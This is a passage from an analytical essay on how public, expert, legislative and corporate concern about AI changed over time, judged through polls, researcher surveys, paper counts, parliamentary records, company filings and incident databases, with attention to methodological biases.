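Other polls can't safely fill the gap between 2015 and 2023. Hot Air's *Poll* (2019) reports a survey by Scott Rasmussen in which 57% of American voters called AI at least somewhat of a threat to the human race. This figure doesn't show that the whole rise between Monmouth's two polls had happened by 2019, because Rasmussen surveyed voters, not all adults, and asked whether AI was a threat rather than whether people were worried about one. The published results, 57% yes and 43% no, also leave no room for people who weren't sure.

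A stricter question produced a much lower figure, so polls from before ChatGPT can be cited as evidence that fear of extinction was either rare or widespread. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. The survey asked what overall effect machines would have on humanity once they could do most economically relevant work better than people. Twelve percent chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction".

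### More concerned than excited

Pew's surveys are the best polling evidence that concern jumped in 2023. Pew asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned hardly changed between November 2021 and mid-December 2022, two weeks after the launch of ChatGPT. By early August 2023, it had risen by 14 points.

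The 2021 question was slightly different. It described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples, which may have made AI sound harmless. If this lowered the concern recorded in 2021, real concern may have fallen a little over the following year. The wording has stayed the same since December 2022, so a change in wording can't explain the later jump.

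In Pew's surveys, the share of U.S. adults who are more concerned than excited about AI has been almost flat since 2023, but age groups moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, the share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64 (Pew Research Center, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). Between 2023 and 2025, concern fell by nine points among Republicans and rose by five among Democrats (Pew Research Center, 2025).

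The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years also rose, from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Europeans did not become more pessimistic about AI's effect on work between 2017 and 2024.

### Worry when asked and worry unprompted

People may say they are worried about something only because a pollster has just brought it up. In 2021, Pew Research Center asked people who were more concerned than excited about AI to explain their main reason in their own words. *AI and Human Enhancement* reports that 19% mentioned lost jobs, 16% privacy, surveillance or hacking, and 12% the loss of human connection or human qualities. Only 8% mentioned AI becoming too powerful.

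These percentages apply to the 37% of adults who were more concerned than excited, so the 8% is about 3% of all adults, compared with the 44% who told Monmouth in 2015 that they were worried about human existence. The true figure is probably higher, because people who felt equally concerned and excited may have had the same fear. Even so, most people who were uneasy about AI in 2021 did not think first of machines taking over.

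Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 American adults on 14 April 2023 and estimated that 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Less than three months earlier, most respondents to Monmouth's poll had said they were worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence. The results are compatible, since people can find a danger alarming when asked about it but seldom think about it otherwise.

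Pew had already raised the subject of AI in its survey before asking the open question, so the answers were not fully unprompted. A better test would use a question that doesn't mention AI, such as Gallup's long-running question about the most important problem facing the United States. Counting the answers that name AI each year since 2009 would show when people began to raise it themselves.

### How polls can imitate a trend

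A change of wording may explain part of the rise in fear in Chapman's surveys. In 2022, 27.6% of respondents were afraid or very afraid of "computers replacing people in the workforce". Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2024* (2024) reports 46.8%, but for "AI" replacing people. Without a survey that asked about both in the same year, there is no way to tell how much of the 19-point difference came from the new word. Some of it was probably real, since Pew's measure also jumped. Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (2025) uses "artificial intelligence (AI)" again, so the smaller rise to 49.2% is easier to trust.

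An earlier Chapman survey suggests that fear of losing work to machines changed little in the years before ChatGPT. Good Morning America reports that 28.9% of Americans were afraid of robots replacing the workforce in 2015, close to the figures for computers in 2020/21 and 2022. But the wording differs here too, since the 2015 figure is about robots and the later ones are about computers.

Any rise in fear of AI between 2015 and 2018 would need to be compared with the rise in other fears. In 2015, only one item on Chapman's list frightened more than half of Americans, but by 2018 at least ten did. A sociologist who works on the survey said Americans had become "more afraid of everything" (Chapman University, 2024). General anxiety about work can't explain the later jump, however, because fear of being unemployed fell from 43.9% in 2022 to 30.1% in 2024.

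Two polls from the same year can suggest opposite conclusions. Stevens Institute of Technology (2021) reported that 48% of Americans thought the positives of greater AI use outweighed the negatives, and 29% thought the reverse. In Pew's 2021 survey, people who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by two to one. Stevens asked people to weigh AI's effects, while Pew asked how they felt about it, and a person can expect AI to be useful and still feel uneasy about it. Plotting the Stevens result before the Pew result on one chart would wrongly suggest that public confidence had fallen sharply.

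The way people take a survey also affects their answers. They tend to give more socially acceptable answers to an interviewer than on a web page, and are more likely to choose "not sure" when they can see it as an option. Monmouth used the telephone both times, so this doesn't affect its comparison much. Pew's panel answered entirely online until June 2024, but some members have since answered by telephone. That change came too late to cause the jump in 2023, though it may slightly affect comparisons with later years.

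Growing familiarity with AI could also change the results, because informed people may answer differently from those who know little about it. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI rose from 12% in Monmouth's 2015 poll to 35% in 2023, while the share who had heard nothing fell from 35% to 13%. In 2015, existential worry was 44% among those who had heard a lot, 42% among those who had heard a little and 47% among those who had heard nothing. If each group had kept its 2015 level of worry, the 2023 mix would give

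0.35 × 44% + 0.52 × 42% + 0.13 × 47% = 43%

The increase in the share of informed people therefore can't by itself explain the rise to 55%. But people may have understood the term differently over time, even where the question's wording was identical. Someone who heard "artificial intelligence" in 2015 might have thought of Siri or a film robot, while someone in 2023 might have thought of a program that could write an essay.

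These figures are also some evidence against the idea that news coverage simply frightens people. In both years, people who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried for human existence as those who had heard less. Awareness rose most among adults under 35, but their worry rose only from 42% to 46%, while worry among those aged 55 and over rose from 49% to 61%. However, differences in education may hide an effect of coverage. In 2015, college graduates had heard more about AI than other people but were much less worried, so the news could have raised their worry from an even lower level.

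### Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers' answers are not evidence of what the public thinks. In 2016, Katja Grace led a survey of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Respondents were asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%.

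Grace and her colleagues repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with 738 replies, and in the autumn of 2023, with 2,778 replies from a wider range of conferences. The median was 5% both times. By this measure, researchers took the danger seriously six years before ChatGPT, and their concern did not grow before its launch or in the year after.

But the median can stay the same when opinions shift if many people choose the same round number. Suppose 40 of 100 researchers answer 1%, 20 answer 5% and 40 answer 10%. If nine researchers switch from 1% to 10%, the median is still 5%. Fewer than a quarter of the researchers invited to each round took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply.

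The 5% also can't be compared with the 12% of Americans in Zhang and Dafoe's survey who expected disaster, because it is the chance that a typical researcher gave to disaster rather than the share of researchers who expected it. The researcher surveys began too late to test Bart Selman's impression that many of his colleagues became more worried between 2009 and 2014.

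## Evidence from research papers, parliaments and other documents

The surveys of AI researchers began in 2016, but researchers' papers go back decades. Each paper has a date, as do speeches in parliament, ethics guidelines and company reports. These documents show what specialists, officials and executives said or wrote themselves, without an editor deciding whether it was news. They also mislead in ways that newspapers do not, mainly because most of them aren't warnings.

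### Research papers

For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched three academic databases for papers published between 1985 and 2019. They adjusted their queries until about 90% of a sample of results were relevant, but they did not measure what share of all relevant papers the queries found. Papers on AI ethics increased steadily from 2003 and very quickly from 2010, around the time that AI coverage in the New York Times also began to grow quickly. Papers on AI policy were rare until 2018.

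These are raw counts, and AI research as a whole was growing too. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers more than quadrupled between 1998 and 2018, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) from Stanford University's AI Index project. Papers on AI ethics had to grow faster than that to make up a larger share of AI research. The leading conferences later grew even faster. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five of them in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, although one of the five, IJCAI, did not meet in 2014, which exaggerates the increase.

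Growth in AI safety research can look considerably smaller when measured as a share of all AI papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University estimates in *The state of global AI research* that AI safety research grew by 315% from 2017 to 2022, while AI research as a whole grew by 121%. The number of safety papers therefore roughly quadrupled, but their share of AI research rose only about 1.9-fold (4.15 ÷ 2.21).

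That is still a clear rise before ChatGPT, though the observatory's headline figure doesn't show it. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* puts safety at about 2% of AI research for 2017 to 2022, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gives about 2% again for 2018 to 2023, despite a big jump in 2023. Both figures are six-year averages with five years in common, so they would barely differ even if the yearly share was rising.

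The worldwide share of AI papers about safety also depends on which countries publish most. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that 5% of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 were about safety, compared with 1% of Chinese ones. If China's output grew from half of the two countries' total to three-quarters, the combined share would fall from 3% to 2%, even if researchers in both countries remained just as interested in safety.

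### What counts as a safety paper

ETO's definition is very broad and includes explainable software, gender bias and attacks that corrupt training data. Another Georgetown study, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, used eight clusters of safety research, which contained just over 15,000 of 1.9 million AI papers, or 0.8%.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a much narrower definition, counting only papers about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Silva used a language model to apply this definition to the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Only 34 papers qualified in 2020 (0.5%), compared with 160 in 2023 (1.5%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). By this measure, nearly all the growth came after ChatGPT. When Silva checked papers that an earlier study had classified as safety papers, only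 27% met the narrower definition. Most of the others were about reliability or general machine learning.

Silva also counted ethics papers, which increased from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025. Their share of all conference papers rose only from 4.6% to 6.0%, because the conferences nearly tripled in size.

A paper on AI safety does not necessarily express worry. Of the 2,182 that Silva found, 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, and only 28 were mainly about controlling AI systems, deception by them, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Silva wants to show that the field neglects harm to Black people, and chose the narrow definition because AI companies use it to decide which risks require action. The papers that Juric and colleagues found are even less like warnings. Research on making AI systems interpretable contributed most to the growth, and the journal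 with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*.

Title searches are simpler but miss a lot. In *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) searched the titles of 110,108 papers for 28 words, including "ethics", "privacy" and "unemployment". The words became more common at two of the six conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, with no clear trend at the other four. Matches peaked at only about 12 per 1,000 papers. But when one of these words appeared in an abstract, it was also in the title only 11.5% of the time, so interest was probably much higher than the title counts suggest. AI Index (2021) reports newer results from the same university, which show that the number of papers with such titles had risen significantly since 2015, while the average number of matches per paper remained low.

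New journals and conferences also add papers. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021) lists six journals on AI ethics founded in the previous five years and an annual conference that began in 2018. People start a journal because its subject interests them, but its editors then need articles every year, whether or not anyone has become more worried.

For existential risk alone, the best starting point is the review by Bareis and colleagues, who put a list of the 81 papers they reviewed online, so anyone can sort them by year. This would date the concern too late, because the review leaves out blogs and books. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy published an earlier survey of the debate in a physics journal in December 2014, when there were already enough proposals for dealing with catastrophic AI risk to fill a review article.

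### Ethics guidelines

By 2020, the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch had listed at least 160 sets of principles for using AI responsibly, most of them only a few years old. Governments, companies, professional bodies and campaigners had written them. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena analysed 84 such documents in 2019 and found that 88% came out after 2016.

Guidelines can show when an organisation decided it needed a public position on AI, which a newspaper might never report. They are weak evidence of how worried it was, because a company may publish principles because its competitors have or because it hopes to avoid regulation. The number of guidelines is also hard to convert into a rate, since nobody knows how many organisations could have written them in a given year. An inventory compiled in 2020 may miss older documents that have disappeared from the web.

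### The US Congress

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* counts mentions of AI in congressional bills, committee reports and Congressional Research Service briefings. From 2001 to 2016, each two-year session had between 4 and 25 mentions. The count then rose from 17 in 2015–16 to 149 in 2017–18 and 506 in 2019–20.

Mentions of AI therefore began to rise later in Congress than in the press. AI's share of New York Times coverage rose about fourfold between 2009 and 2016, while the congressional count did not rise. The congressional counts, 18 followed by 17, are small, but if mentions occurred independently, they would rule out an underlying increase of more than about twofold. The later jump in Congress measures interest in AI rather than concern about its dangers, because a bill to fund research counts as much as a bill to restrict facial recognition.

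The first congressional hearing solely about AI took place in November 2016, according to Senator Ted Cruz's office (*Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*). The technology site Inverse reports that at that hearing, Senator Bill Nelson spoke about robots taking people's jobs and asked what the country would do if a whole occupation was "suddenly displaced".

But this was only the first hearing under the name "artificial intelligence". The business-machine industry had already told Congress in testimony that electronic brains did not destroy jobs, and in 1964 Congress set up a national commission on automation and its effects on work. Anyone who searched for "artificial intelligence" would conclude that official concern about jobs began at least half a century later than it did.

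In October 2016, the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* described a scenario in which superintelligent machines escape human control and people might die out. It concluded that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy. This partly supports Nicolas Kayser-Bril's claim that governments considered only proven risks before 2023, because officials decided not to act on the warning, though they did mention it in print.

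Bills are better evidence of action than mentions are. AI Index found one federal bill related to AI in 2015 and 130 in 2021, only 2% of which became law. State bills rose from two in 2012 to 131 in 2021. The two from 2012 were about special driving licence endorsements for driverless cars, and AI Index calls them the first. However, they are only the first in its state data, which begin in 2012. Nevada had passed a law on driverless cars in 2011 that defined "artificial intelligence".

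### The British Parliament

On 17 June 2013, shortly after the United Nations report on killer robots, the Labour MP Nia Griffith opened a House of Commons debate on them (Parallel Parliament, 2013). Stop Killer Robots' *United Kingdom debating killer robots* says the minister, Alistair Burt, refused to support a moratorium.

In April 2016, a speaker in the House of Lords warned that accountants could become "surplus to requirements" and that AI threatened large-scale social disruption (Parallel Parliament's *Technology and People* (2016)). When the Lords debated a report by their AI committee two and a half years later, one speaker listed fraud, impersonation, fake news and personalised campaign messages among the hazards of AI (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018)).

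The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* counted 1,025 of these speeches that mentioned AI between 2015 and July 2022, with four in 2015 and a peak of over 250 in 2018. The 2019 AI Index also shows a peak in 2018 and found few mentions before 2016 in the British, Canadian or American legislatures. A later edition found that mentions of AI in the records of 25 countries grew 7.7-fold from 2016 to 2021.

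The Helsinki project sorted sentences about AI into four groups, which turned out to be about healthcare, data protection, Brexit and industry. A new group about risk appeared in a second set of debates, from December 2022 to April 2024. The blog post treats this as a recent shift in what politicians discussed.

The difference between the two sets may largely reflect a change in method. The first set contained every speech that mentioned AI, even in passing, while the second contained only debates with AI in their title. Speakers in a debate about AI are more likely to discuss its risks than someone who mentions it once in a speech about hospitals. The researcher also fixed the number of groups at four, so the program could have merged a smaller subject into a larger one. Peers discussed AI's risks in the 2016 and 2018 debates, before ChatGPT, even though the program found no separate topic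 for risk.

### Company reports

American listed companies file an annual report called a 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Since December 2005, most have had to include a section on the main risks to their business, so these reports can be used to find when a company first told investors that AI could harm it. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) searched about 7,000 of the reports for each year from 2020 to 2024, which is too late to find the first example.

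In August 2018, Microsoft warned investors that flawed algorithms or biased data could damage its reputation or make it legally liable. Alphabet, Google's parent company, added a similar warning in February 2019. These are two well-known early cases, but smaller companies may have issued such warnings earlier. A search of all 10-Ks (annual reports) from 2005 onwards would show whether they did.

These sections describe risks to shareholders, who can lose money from a lawsuit over biased software even if nobody fears for humanity. Companies also have a legal reason to list every conceivable risk, because investors may sue over any they leave out. Once a few large companies mention AI, other companies' lawyers are likely to copy the wording. A sudden increase in mentions of AI could therefore reflect a change in legal advice.

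An earlier series covers executives' calls with investors, but it counts any mention of AI, not only warnings. According to the 2019 AI Index, AI came up in 0.01% of calls in 2010 and 0.42% in 2018. If the 3,000 companies covered each held four calls a year, this 42-fold rise was from about one call a year to 50.

### Google Books

Google's Ngram Viewer shows how often a phrase appears in millions of scanned books from several centuries, adjusted for the number of words printed each year. It is a limited measure of general interest because it doesn't show what people read. Eitan Pechenick, Christopher Danforth and Peter Dodds pointed out in 2015 that the collection contains roughly one copy of each book. Nick Bostrom's best-seller *Superintelligence* therefore counts no more than a manual that hardly anyone bought.

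They also found that scientific texts make up a growing share of the collection over the twentieth century. This alone can make a technical term seem to spread. If "artificial intelligence" appears ten times per million words in technical books and never in other books, its overall frequency triples from one to three per million when technical books grow from 10% to 30% of the collection, even though the term has not become more common in either kind of book.

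The date a phrase first appears in the viewer is also unreliable, because the viewer leaves out phrases found in fewer than 40 books, and a phrase can circulate for years before it reaches that number. The viewer also does not show whether "existential risk" refers to AI, an asteroid or a failing business. It is a poor measure of worry, but it is useful for learning when a term such as "thinking machine" was replaced by another, which helps in writing a newspaper query.

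### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, collects cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Volunteers and staff add old cases as well as new ones, so every case has at least three dates.

One entry covers the night of 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The public learned of this only in the 1990s, and the database was created a quarter of a century after that. A chart by date of event places the case in 1983, when almost nobody could have been worried by it.

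The date of the first public report is usually the right one for a history of concern. Even with that date, the number of cases per year depends on how hard people have looked for them. Editors in the 2020s can find a recent accident with a web search, but one from 1985 may be recorded only in a local newspaper, so the early decades look safer than they were. The latest year also looks too safe until its cases have been added. Counting only cases that entered the database within a year of happening removes the effect of adding old cases later, but such a series can't start before the database did.

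### Who moved first

The table compares these sources with newspapers and polls.

| Source | Whose concern | Earliest usable year | Denominator | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Specialists | 1985 | All AI papers | Definition of "safety" or "ethics" |
| Ethics guidelines | Specialists, officials, companies | About 2016 | None | Organisations imitate each other |
| US congressional documents | Officials | 2001 | All bills and reports | Mentions of AI need not be about harm |
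| British parliamentary speeches | Officials | 2015 for existing counts; the archive is much older | All speeches | Older terms for AI |
| US company annual reports | Companies | 2005 | All annual reports | Lawyers' caution |
| Google Books | General | 1950s for "artificial intelligence" | All words in the collection | Growing share of scientific texts |
| Incident databases | Mostly specialists | 2020 by date of entry | Number of AI systems in use, which is unknown | Old cases added later |
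| Newspapers | General | 1851 | All articles | Search terms and gaps in archives |
| Opinion polls | General | 1987 | People surveyed | Changes of wording |

Most of these series rose before ChatGPT, but at different times. The number of papers on AI ethics and the amount of AI coverage in the New York Times both began to grow faster around 2010. Legislators followed between 2016 and 2018, most of the guidelines date from after 2016, and Microsoft and Alphabet added their warnings in 2018 and 2019. Officials and large companies therefore mostly followed the press, although the British debate on killer robots in 2013 was an early exception.

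Whether specialists or journalists became concerned first is harder to establish. Individual specialists raised concerns before journalists did, since reporters were usually quoting them, as in the coverage of the AAAI panel in 2009. But the yearly counts are too close together to show which group as a whole grew more concerned first, especially as a paper published in 2010 may have been written a year or two earlier.

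The fear of losing control of AI, however, appeared in newspapers in 2009 and 2014, yet even in 2020 only one in 200 papers at the main conferences met Silva's definition of safety, which also covers many other topics. The specialists who worried about loss of control in those years published mostly in books, on blogs and in small journals, so anyone who looked only at the leading conferences would conclude that the press raised the concern first.
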